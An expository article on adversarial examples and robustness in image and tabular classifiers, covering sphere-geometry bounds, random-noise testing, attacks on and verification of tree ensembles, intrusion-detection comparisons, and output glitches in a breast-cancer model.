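Further training can introduce errors. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with every coefficient in range and trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could again find errors by searching. Points close to a single axis are so rare that they have almost no effect on the average loss.

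### Why rare errors are close to typical points

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit, for every model on this task, on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the errors cover a share μ of the sphere's surface, then by a theorem from 1977 this distance is greatest when they form a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a sphere, like the area around the North Pole.

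It remains to work out where the cap begins. Let it contain all points whose first coordinate is greater than t. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. With many dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point follows nearly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the cap's share of the surface is 1 − Φ(t√n). Setting this equal to μ gives

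t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For a cap covering one millionth of the surface, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 4.75 and √500 is about 22.4, so the cap begins at t = 0.21. A typical point has a first coordinate within about 0.045 of zero, so it is about 0.21 from the cap. On the Earth, a cap covering a millionth of the surface would extend only 13 kilometres from the pole. In 500 dimensions, it extends to within about 12 degrees of the equator, and nearly all points are near the equator.

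The distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. If 1% of the surface is misclassified, the cap begins at 0.10, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the results from 60 trained networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum possible for that rate. So on this task, these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

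The bound assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly and that the model makes some errors. It doesn't make errors inevitable, as the perfect quadratic network shows. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. It works because two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. With radii of 1 and 1.3, two inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. Distances to a few training points are therefore enough to tell which sphere a point is on.

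### Why the bound doesn't carry over to photographs

A sphere varies equally in every direction, but images don't. In the handwritten digits of MNIST, about 100 directions account for most of the variation. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set that contains 1% of the digit images but is, on average, 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. A network trained on attacked images had twice the error rate, 1.4%, and an estimated distance of 5.0. For digits, the error rate only loosely constrains the distance to errors, and training can increase that distance without reducing the error rate.

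More general theorems show that adversarial examples are inevitable for any data spread widely enough over a cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this condition on three image collections. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a box around all the images of one class had an average volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, where the cube of all possible images has a volume of 1. For data this concentrated, the lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it gives no information.

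Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution across the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested. For one classifier of the seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the errors were roughly twice as far away in straight-line distance, even though the attacks were harder to see. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, which by itself probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in real images.

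### A thin surface in a large space

The spheres occupy all but one of the available dimensions, whereas photographs occupy far fewer. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) therefore study data on a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. When the codimension, d − k, is high, many directions lead off the surface to places without data. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within some distance ε of the surface, a region they call a tube.

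One of their results concerns how densely training points must cover the surface. Let r be the distance from the data to the ideal boundary halfway between two classes. An input in the tube is at most ε from its own class's surface, so it is at least 2r − ε from the other class. If every point on the surface has a training point within δ, the input has a correctly labelled one within ε + δ. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore right if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, which means

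δ ≤ 2(r − ε)

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised version of adversarial training, which guarantees the right label only inside a ball of radius r around each training point. The input must lie in one of these balls, so δ can be at most r − ε, half the spacing that nearest neighbour allows. On a surface with many dimensions, halving the spacing takes far more points. For two parallel flat surfaces, they prove that this version of adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbour, which is at least 1,024 times as many when k = 20.

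Balls can cover the whole surface and still miss nearly all of the tube. At height h above a flat surface, a ball of radius 1 has a cross-section of radius √(1 − h²), which shrinks to nothing at height 1. When the codimension is high, most of the tube's volume is close to that height. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two squares of side 20 that lie 2 apart. With a grid of 225 training points on each square, balls of radius 1 cover both squares. By their formula, the share of the tube inside the balls is at most about 3.5/d in d dimensions, which is 35% in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.35% in 1,000. Training a network on attacks within the balls does not guarantee that it classifies the rest of the tube correctly.

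They then trained networks in this way on the two squares. Attacks still succeeded with changes smaller than 1, and the change needed shrank as the codimension grew. Nearest neighbour made no errors with the same 450 training points. The networks did better with 6,498 points but were still less robust than nearest neighbour with 450.

In a second experiment, with data on two circles, over 85% of the attacks on ordinary networks pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data, regardless of the codimension. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves, but these errors lie off the data surface, so reducing the ordinary test error to zero would not remove them.

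Nearest neighbour works well when the training points densely sample a surface with few dimensions. On the two 500-dimensional spheres, r is 0.15, so even the weakest guarantee requires a training point within 0.3 of every point, which would take more than 10²⁶⁰ training points. With any realistic number, nearest neighbour labels outer points "inner", because an outer point is typically 1.84 from outer training points but only 1.64 from inner ones.

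The comparison on MNIST also depends on which classifier the attack targets. When attacks targeting an adversarially trained network changed each pixel by up to 0.5, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbour got 78% of the same images right. An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it but left the network's answers unchanged. However, some of the images this attack produced had begun to look like other digits, so the network may have been wrong to keep its answers.

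In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in about 10 to 20. Nearly all of the set of images the network accepts is therefore an unsupported region, away from the data. The set includes images that look like noise to a person, and it spreads across so many dimensions that it comes close to almost any input. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer dimensions were more robust. The high figure may partly come from the method, because the starting noise already varies in every dimension.

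### Why random noise misses the errors

A random change rarely finds such an error, even if it is much larger than the smallest change that would. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate the odds for a flat boundary at distance ε from an input with n numbers. For a change picked evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

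½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

A random change spreads its length over all n directions, so only about 1/√n of it points towards the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √n is about 55. A random change five times as long as the shortest attack therefore typically moves the image only about a tenth of the way to the boundary, and the chance of crossing is at most 3 in 10²⁸. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found that linear classifiers tolerate random noise √n times as large as the worst-case change.

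Sutton and colleagues extend this to whole classes of data, using two overlapping balls of radius 1, one per class, and a flat boundary halfway between their centres. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and each centre is 0.05 from the boundary. Almost every point is then on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of 0.05 give or take a few hundredths. An adversarial change of size 0.1 can cause practically any of these points to be misclassified, but a random change of size 0.5 does so only about 4 times in a million.

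Random noise tests don't reveal the weakness because a small margin separates the data from the boundary. In a variant with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, many points lie extremely close to the boundary, and random changes still cause errors however many dimensions there are. A margin is desirable in itself, but it makes noise tests less informative.

To test this on images, they found a successful attack on each image and then tried 2,000 random changes several times as large as the attack. For the three smaller collections, the networks had to tell only two classes apart, and the table gives the median over several pairs of classes.

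| Test images | Numbers per image | Correctly labelled images that an attack could flip | Of these, flipped by any of 2,000 random changes 5 times as long | The same, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
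| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

The ImageNet rows fit the theory best, because noise ten times as long as the attack almost never flipped an image. For CIFAR-10, noise worked far more often than it would if the boundary were flat. At ten times the length, the formula gives each random change at most a one in ten million chance of flipping an image, so 2,000 changes should flip about one image in 5,000, but they flipped two in five. Either the boundaries curve around the images or they are closer than the attacks showed. A single random change still usually failed. For one aeroplane photograph that noise did flip, only 4 of the 2,000 changes worked.

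Adding noise during training doesn't solve the problem either. With strong noise, accuracy at telling aeroplanes from cars fell from 96.5% to 89.5%, and attacks succeeded on 74% of the correctly labelled images, down from 87%. For birds and cats, accuracy fell and attacks succeeded more often. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that training on random changes improves resistance to noise but leaves almost no resistance to worst-case changes.

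Researchers therefore treat these as two separate properties. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, defined as the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes. If the only threat is random sensor noise, this is the right property to measure, and random sampling measures it well.

Testing an image with random noise doesn't establish a robust radius. Suppose an engineer applies a million random changes of length δ to a CIFAR-10 image and the label never changes. Probably fewer than 3 in a million such changes would flip it. If the boundary is flat, it is then at least 0.08δ from the image, or about 0.012δ for an ImageNet image. If the boundary can have any shape, the test supports no radius, because a thin region of another class can reach right up to the image and still be missed by a million samples. Ruling out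 such a region takes formal verification.

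## Tree ensembles and other models reading handwritten digits

Random forests and boosted trees are tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. In each tree, an input follows the tests down to a leaf, the end of a branch, which stores a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees and accepts the input if the total is above zero. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and together the trees divide it into far more boxes than any single tree does, most of which contain no training example.

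### Boxes that no example reaches

Two trees with one test each are enough to show this. Tree A tests whether x₁ is below 0.4, and tree B tests whether x₂ is below 0.6, which divides the plane into four boxes. Suppose the training data contain two accepted points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). They fall in the lower left and upper right boxes, and together they reach all four leaves. But neither point falls in the lower right or upper left box, where the total combines leaf values that never occur together in training.

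The table gives three sets of leaf values that all accept both training points. (In a real ensemble, the values would also depend on other trees and on rejected examples, which are left out here.)

| Model | Tree A: x₁ below 0.4 / not | Tree B: x₂ below 0.6 / not | Total at (0, 0) | Total at (1, 1) | Lower right box | Upper left box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | +1 / +2 | +2 / +1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
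| Gap on the line | +3 / −1 | −1 / +3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Rejected corner | −1 / +3 | +3 / −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the lower right box between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), and the "gap on the line" model rejects that stretch. The "rejected corner" model instead rejects a box that the line never enters. No choice of leaf values can reject both empty boxes, because the sum of their totals equals the sum of the two filled boxes' totals, and that sum is positive. Ensembles of deeper trees can reject both.

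An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the list of these leaves is its output configuration. All inputs with the same configuration lie in one box and get the same prediction. The number of boxes grows quickly even when each tree has only one test. For example, 30 such trees can place three thresholds on each of ten features, which produces 4¹⁰ boxes, or about a million. An ensemble of B trees of depth d has at most 2^(d·B) configurations. The actual number is lower because some leaves have incompatible conditions. If one leaf requires a feature to be below 0 and another requires it to be above 5, no input can reach both.

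In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) counted the configurations that remain for a dataset of California house prices with eight features and 20,600 examples. They used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and limited each tree to a depth of 5. Six trees gave 62,248 configurations, seven gave 173,826 and eight gave 385,214. Even if every example fell in a different configuration, about 95% of the eight-tree model's configurations would be empty. Practical ensembles often have a hundred trees or more.

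An empty box isn't necessarily a mistake. The leaf values usually carry over sensibly from nearby boxes, which is why ensembles predict new inputs well. But the training data don't check the result, and two thresholds close together can make a box so thin that ordinary testing misses it. (If a model's output jumps inside such a thin interval and then jumps back, the interval is a glitch, which the next section covers.)

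### Finding the nearest box with another label

An input's robust radius in a tree ensemble is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) showed how to compute this distance exactly by turning the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

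The program has one variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the input passes the test and 0 if it fails. It has another variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Constraints keep the variables consistent with each other:

- Exactly one leaf in each tree has the value 1, and it must be the leaf to which the test results lead.
- Tests on the same feature must agree. An input below 0.4 is also below 0.7, so the variable for "below 0.4" can't exceed the one for "below 0.7".
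- The sum of the chosen leaf values must give a different label from the original input's.

The solver searches for the combination closest to the original input among those that satisfy the constraints. If a feature has to move into another interval between thresholds, the shortest move stops at the interval's nearest edge. Each feature can therefore add only a few possible amounts to the total distance, so that distance can be written as a weighted sum of the test variables.

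For the "gap on the line" model, let p be 1 if x₁ is below 0.4 and let q be 1 if x₂ is below 0.6. Tree A then contributes 3p − (1 − p) and tree B contributes −q + 3(1 − q), which add up to 4p − 4q + 2. If we start from (0, 0) and measure distance as the sum of the changes, the program is

minimise 0.4(1 − p) + 0.6(1 − q), subject to 4p − 4q + 2 ≤ 0

Only p = 0 and q = 1 satisfy the constraint, so the smallest change raises x₁ to 0.4 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The robust radius of (0, 0) is 0.4.

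When the solver finishes, it has found a differently labelled input and proved that none is closer, whereas an ordinary attack only finds such an input. But the solver can take a long time. The program it solves grows in proportion to the ensemble, but Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an ensemble accepts any input at all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

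Their proof turns a logic puzzle, a list of conditions that must all hold at once, into a tree ensemble. Each condition becomes one tree, which outputs 1 if the condition holds and minus the total number of conditions if it fails. A single failure makes the sum negative, so the ensemble accepts an input only if that input solves the puzzle. Trees trained on real data are usually much easier to search than these artificial ones.

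### Telling a 2 from a 6

Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The models learned from 11,876 MNIST images. Kantchelian and colleagues then picked 100 test images that every model labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would flip each model's answer. They measured the change in four ways:

- the number of changed pixels (L₀)
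- the sum of the changes (L₁)
- the straight-line distance (L₂)
- the largest change to any one pixel (L∞)

| Model | Test error | Search | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact | At the bottom on all four measures, with the random forest |
| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | Exact | At the bottom on all four measures, with the boosted trees |
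| Linear model with few large weights | 1.5% | Exact | Clearly lower than the other linear model |
| Linear model with spread-out weights | 1.5% | Exact | Clearly higher than the other linear model |
| Combination of 30 linear pieces per class | 0.20% | Exact | Very similar to the neural network |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best found | Very similar to the linear pieces |
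| Kernel support vector machine | 0.25% | Best found | Apparently the highest |

The kernel support vector machine labels an input by its similarity to stored training examples, which fades smoothly with distance. For this model and the neural network, Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact method and relied on ordinary attacks. A better attack might have found smaller changes, so the table may overstate how robust these two models are. But they had exact searches for both the trees and the combination of linear pieces, and the trees were still easier to fool, so a more thorough search doesn't fully explain the trees' low ranking.

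Thresholds probably explain much of the trees' weakness. When a pixel barely crosses a threshold, the tree switches to another leaf, and the score changes by the full difference between the two leaf values. A tiny change to many pixels can switch several trees to other leaves at once. A network's score, by contrast, changes continuously with its input, though it can still change steeply.

AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether deep networks are unusually susceptible to adversarial examples. A common explanation is that networks behave almost linearly, so many small changes to the input add up. Kantchelian and colleagues found that negligible changes to an image of a handwritten digit could also change the answers of tree ensembles, which are extremely non-linear. Some people had expected random forests to hold up better because they are non-linear. They also pointed out that a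 forest would have no flaw if the only way to fool it were to turn a 2 into something that really looks like a 6, but the changes in the experiment were too small to do that.

The experiment is a narrow basis for ranking families of models. It covers one pair of digits and one small network, and trees are rarely the best choice for images. It shows that the weakness isn't unique to deep networks, but a large modern network could be better or worse than these trees.

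As in Gilmer and colleagues' digit experiment, the error rate was a poor guide to robustness. Five of the seven models misclassified 0.20% to 0.25% of test images but differed clearly in how easy they were to fool.

### Training trees to resist changes

If empty boxes cause the problem, one remedy is to put training examples in them. Kantchelian and colleagues call their version adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to worsen the current ensemble's predictions as much as possible. They added the altered images to the training data with their original labels, which were still correct because changing 28 of 784 pixels is too little to make a 2 look like a 6.

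The exact search would have been too slow for this training, which instead used a faster method. The method repeatedly makes the single-pixel change that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction, and it finds each change by visiting every node of every tree at most once. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble trained on more than 11 million altered images, though never on more than 24,000 at a time. The trees needed six levels instead of four, and the test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

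The hardened ensemble was more robust than the kernel support vector machine when measured by the number of changed pixels, but clearly less robust than the original boosted trees by the other three measures. It was trained on large changes to a few pixels, and it became more sensitive to small changes spread over many.

The hardened model's gain in L₀ is less certain than its losses on the other three measures. The exact search hadn't finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues report the smallest change it found within an hour. If a closer error exists, the gain in L₀ is smaller than it appears. On the other three measures, the search had already found errors closer than the original model's nearest ones.

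A later method, GROOT, chooses thresholds that inputs are less likely to cross after a change of a chosen size. Devos and colleagues compared it with XGBoost and ordinary random forests on eight datasets. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and found the smallest distance all features could move, up or down, to flip the label. The table gives the median distance, with accuracy on unaltered inputs in brackets.

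| Dataset | Features | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 0.032 (88%) | 0.056 (86%) | 0.11 (79%) |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.017 (99%) | 0.036 (93%) | 0.32 (91%) |
| higgs | 33 | 0.0051 (85%) | 0.012 (83%) | 0.16 (69%) |
| covtype | 54 | 0.014 (89%) | 0.08 (76%) | 0.5 (69%) |
| spambase | 57 | 0.0021 (95%) | 0.0026 (92%) | 0.05 (83%) |
| webspam | 254 | 0.0014 (99%) | 0.0041 (93%) | 0.083 (80%) |
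| MNIST, 2 against 4 | 784 | 0.032 (99%) | 0.0098 (98%) | 0.4 (97%) |
| Fashion MNIST, pullover against coat | 784 | 0.016 (87%) | 0.04 (84%) | 0.018 (71%) |

On the digits, GROOT increased the median distance about twelvefold over XGBoost and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' measurements help explain why this was possible. Different digits in MNIST are far enough apart to allow a robust radius of about 0.37. XGBoost's median was 0.032, about eight of the 255 steps between black and white, which is well below what the data allowed.

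GROOT did much worse on clothing, although Devos and colleagues trained it against changes of the same size, 0.4. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the median distance was smaller than the random forest's. Pullovers and coats probably look too alike to allow such a wide margin. On most of the other datasets, GROOT made the trees harder to fool but much less accurate, by up to 20 percentage points compared with XGBoost.

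### Proving robustness box by box

Because an ensemble has a finite number of boxes, a program can in principle check every one. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE, a tool that does this. VoTE splits the region to be checked along the tests of the first tree, then splits each piece along the tests of the next tree, and so on. When two tests contradict each other, the resulting piece is empty, and VoTE drops it along with all the combinations that would have followed from it. Each piece that remains after the last tree is a box with a single known output, and a separate program checks whether that output meets the requirement.

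To test robustness, VoTE starts with a small cube around a test input and checks whether every box in it has the correct label. If one box fails, VoTE returns it as a counterexample. If none fails, VoTE has proved that every input in the cube gets the correct label, including inputs in thin boxes that random tests would miss.

The method works well when there are few features, because the trees then test the same ones and many combinations of leaves are contradictory. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles to predict from six numbers whether two moving vehicles would collide. A forest of 25 trees of depth 20 has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, but VoTE checked 3,000 test inputs in 42 minutes, allowing each number to change by up to 0.05. The forest classified 94.5% of the test inputs correctly, but only 29.6% kept the correct label under all such changes. With depth 10, accuracy fell to 90.0%,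 but 50.3% kept the correct label. Deeper trees fitted the data better but divided the input space into smaller regions.

Training on extra copies of the data with random noise raised the share of robust inputs by up to 10.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. It also made the ensembles harder to check, because the trees grew more branches. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 20, checking time rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

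Handwritten digits are much harder. The images have 784 pixels, so two trees often test different ones, and few combinations of their leaves are contradictory. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani listed every box in the whole input space for up to four trees of depth 10, but gave up on five trees after 72 hours.

They therefore allowed changes of only one grey level, and only within a 5-by-5-pixel window, which they moved across the whole image. Under these limits, VoTE could check larger ensembles.

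| Ensemble | Correct on test images | Correct for every allowed change | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 94.2% | 74.8% | 20 minutes |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 96.4% | 83.7% | 26 minutes |
| Boosted trees, 75 trees, depth 5 | 94.5% | 60.9% | 2 minutes |
| Boosted trees, 300 trees, depth 5 | 95.7% | 68.6% | 26 minutes |
| Boosted trees, 100 trees, depth 10 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 8 minutes |

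Invisible changes could make even the best forest in the table mislabel about one in eight of the test images it had originally got right. In one case, changing a single pixel was enough. These figures are optimistic, since a real disturbance wouldn't stay within one small window. Larger ensembles were more robust here, unlike in the vehicle example, so size alone doesn't predict whether a tree ensemble will be fragile.

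Later tools avoid listing boxes that can't affect the answer. They calculate a rough range for the total score in a region by adding up the lowest leaf values it could reach in each tree, then doing the same for the highest. If the whole range gives the same label, the tool is done with that region. If not, it splits the region along one tree and tries again. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested a version of VoTE that uses this method in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021). They ran it on digits, allowing changes of one grey level anywhere in the image.

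With a limit of 60 seconds per image, VoTE left 84 of roughly 10,500 test images undecided for a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, and 68 for 150 boosted trees of depth 10. Silva, a rival tool by Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella, left slightly more undecided and needed far more memory, about 51 gigabytes for the 75-tree forest against VoTE's 68 megabytes. It had become practical to check changes across the whole image rather than just a small window, though the changes were still very small.

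Verification can also check requirements other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees to imitate a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which other researchers had written ten safety rules. They removed every training example that broke a rule. The models agreed with the held-out data more than 95% of the time, but VoTE found inputs for which some of the models broke four of the ten rules. These inputs lay between the training examples.

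### Flagging unusual combinations of leaves

Another option is to leave the ensemble unchanged and watch for inputs that land in unfamiliar boxes. Devos and colleagues reason that a small adversarial change to an input must change many of the leaves it reaches, because it has to affect enough trees to reverse the total. They therefore measure how unusual an input's output configuration is, meaning the combination of leaves it reaches across the trees.

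The distance between two configurations is the number of trees in which they have different leaves. An input's score is its distance to the nearest correctly classified training example that has the label the model has just predicted:

score(x) = min over such training examples z of the number of trees where leaf(x) ≠ leaf(z)

If an ensemble has 50 trees and the closest such example shares 45 leaves with the input, the score is 5. The operator sets a threshold, and the model declines to answer when the score exceeds it. In a large ensemble, many ordinary inputs also have configurations that are absent from the training data, so the detector has to measure how far a configuration is from familiar ones instead of flagging every new one.

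In the two-tree example, an input in the lower right box differs from each training point in one leaf out of two. That is the largest score possible with two trees, since every leaf has at least one training point. The score therefore can't distinguish a dangerous box from a harmless one in this example, and the method needs many trees whose leaves normally occur together.

Devos and colleagues tested the score on the eight datasets in the table above, with XGBoost, random forests and GROOT. For each model, they created one set of the closest adversarial examples and two sets that allowed changes of two and five times the median distance. They mixed 500 adversarial examples from each set with up to 2,500 ordinary test inputs and compared five ways of telling the two kinds apart. The leaf-based score was best overall and worked about equally well for all three sizes of change.

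The main alternative was to flag inputs the ensemble was unsure about. This worked for the closest adversarial examples, which lie just across the boundary, but often failed when the change was larger. On the phoneme data, a measure of uncertainty averaged 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples and 0.017 for ordinary inputs, but only 0.008 for the set with the largest changes, so the ensemble was more certain of these wrong answers than of its answers on ordinary inputs. General-purpose anomaly detectors, which use the features rather than the leaves, did poorly on most datasets because the altered inputs were still close to real ones.

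A separate test supported the idea behind the score. Devos and colleagues changed the same number of features by the same maximum amount, once adversarially and once at random. The adversarial changes moved examples to different leaves in many more trees. The difference was smaller on the phoneme dataset, which has only five features, because a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use. The detector therefore has a weaker signal when there are few features.

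Computing the score took less than a millisecond per input on average, and it worked almost as well with only a tenth of the training examples as references. Choosing the threshold is harder, because a lower one catches more adversarial examples but also makes the model refuse more ordinary inputs. Devos and colleagues say that the acceptable balance depends on the use. They also warn that the detector may inspire new attacks. Their adversarial examples targeted only the ensemble, so an attacker who also kept the leaf score low would probably evade detection more often.

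The detector doesn't fill gaps or prove that any region is safe. A high score means that the training data offers little support for the answer, but the answer may still be correct. A mislabelled box that shares nearly all its leaves with a training example would get a low score, and the detector would miss it.

### Trees and networks on tables and network traffic

Tree ensembles are most common with tabular data, where each feature has its own meaning, such as the size of a transaction. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how robust they are on such data. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports an attack that needs only the model's answers and often succeeds more than 95% of the time. On a dataset of forest types, its success rates against XGBoost, a random forest, a single decision tree, logistic regression and a transformer for tables were all between 95% and 98%. These rates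 are too similar to be a reason to prefer one family of models over another.

Some attacks make trees look safe when they aren't. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested models that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic, averaging each model's accuracy over changes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. For XGBoost on phishing links, the average was 0.98 under the ZOO attack and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO changes each feature slightly and measures the effect on the score. Inside a box the score is constant, so these measurements don't show which direction to move in. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps those that help, so it can move from one box to another.

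On the same data, a small neural network averaged 0.61 under the stronger of two attacks that used its gradients. Rajhans and Khawarev used different attacks on XGBoost, so its lower score of 0.36 doesn't show that it is less robust than the network. The attacks on the network may also have been too weak. The many-step attack did less damage than the single-step one, which Rajhans and Khawarev traced to a poor choice of step size.

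Two studies of intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that changing features by just 0.01 in standardised units cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%. A neural network kept 95.5% accuracy under the same type of attack. They designed the changes to fool the network and then reused them on the forest, which would seem to favour the forest.

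But the features in that study included timestamps and identifiers of individual connections. If each kind of attack took place at its own time, the timestamp could almost determine the label, and a forest that relied on it would fail after a slight change to it. The score of 26.8% is also very close to the 26.9% that a model would get by labelling all the test traffic harmless. This would fit a single heavily used feature failing for nearly every input at once, though Raj and colleagues attribute the result to the sharp boundaries of trees in general.

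Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed timestamps and connection identifiers from a different dataset. Zaro also let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, but not the server's replies. Against the strongest attacks limited to at most roughly doubling a typical feature, a random forest and XGBoost still detected about 99.7% of malicious traffic, while a convolutional network detected 90.9%. An exact search based on Kantchelian and colleagues' program confirmed the results for the trees, so those results don't depend on a weak attack.

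Trees can therefore be fragile on digits, where an attacker may change every pixel, and robust on traffic, where the attacker can change only half the features. The two traffic studies used different data, features and limits, so they don't establish a general ranking of trees and neural networks. Anyone choosing between them would need to search both as thoroughly as possible for errors caused by changes that could occur in use.

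Zaro also tested inputs further from the training data, by leaving out one family of attacks during training and then checking whether the model detected it. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unfamiliar attacks, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and a transformer 22.8%. The random forest and XGBoost had both been almost perfect on altered versions of familiar attacks. For all four models, a wide margin around known attacks gave little assurance that the model would detect new ones, which can fall in regions the training data doesn't cover.

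## A cancer model whose answer flips and flips back

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained boosted trees to predict whether a breast lump is malignant, using 22 measurements of cell nuclei. The measurements come from images of cells drawn from the lump with a fine needle. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) has 569 such samples. One measurement, "mean concave points", describes how dented the outlines of the nuclei are. Cancer is usually more likely when the outlines are more dented.

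With the other 21 measurements fixed at one set of values, the model puts the likelihood of malignancy at 80% when mean concave points is 0.0507, 29% when it is 0.0526 and 71% when it is 0.0539. With a cut-off at 50%, the answer goes from malignant to benign and back to malignant. Both changes happen within a span of 0.0032, or 1.6% of the feature's recorded range, which runs from 0 to 0.201 according to scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly. If the correct answer is malignant throughout, the middle stretch is a gap, and a patient in it would get a false all-clear.

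### Measuring a glitch

Chandra and colleagues call this pattern a glitch. It consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The output at x is either lower than at both neighbours, which makes a canyon, or higher than at both, which makes a hill. The magnitude of the glitch is

min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

Because the formula takes the smaller of the two jumps, a big drop followed by a slight recovery counts only as a small glitch.

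Suppose a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The output rises by 1 and then falls by 1 over a distance of 0.1, so the magnitude is 10. In the cancer model, the jumps are 0.505 and 0.418 over a distance of 0.0032, and dividing the smaller jump by the distance gives a magnitude of about 130.

A glitch's magnitude depends on the units. If the university marked out of 100 instead of 10, the same glitch would have a magnitude of 1. Chandra and colleagues therefore rescale features to run from 0 to 1 when they compare models. On that scale, the cancer glitch has a magnitude of about 26.

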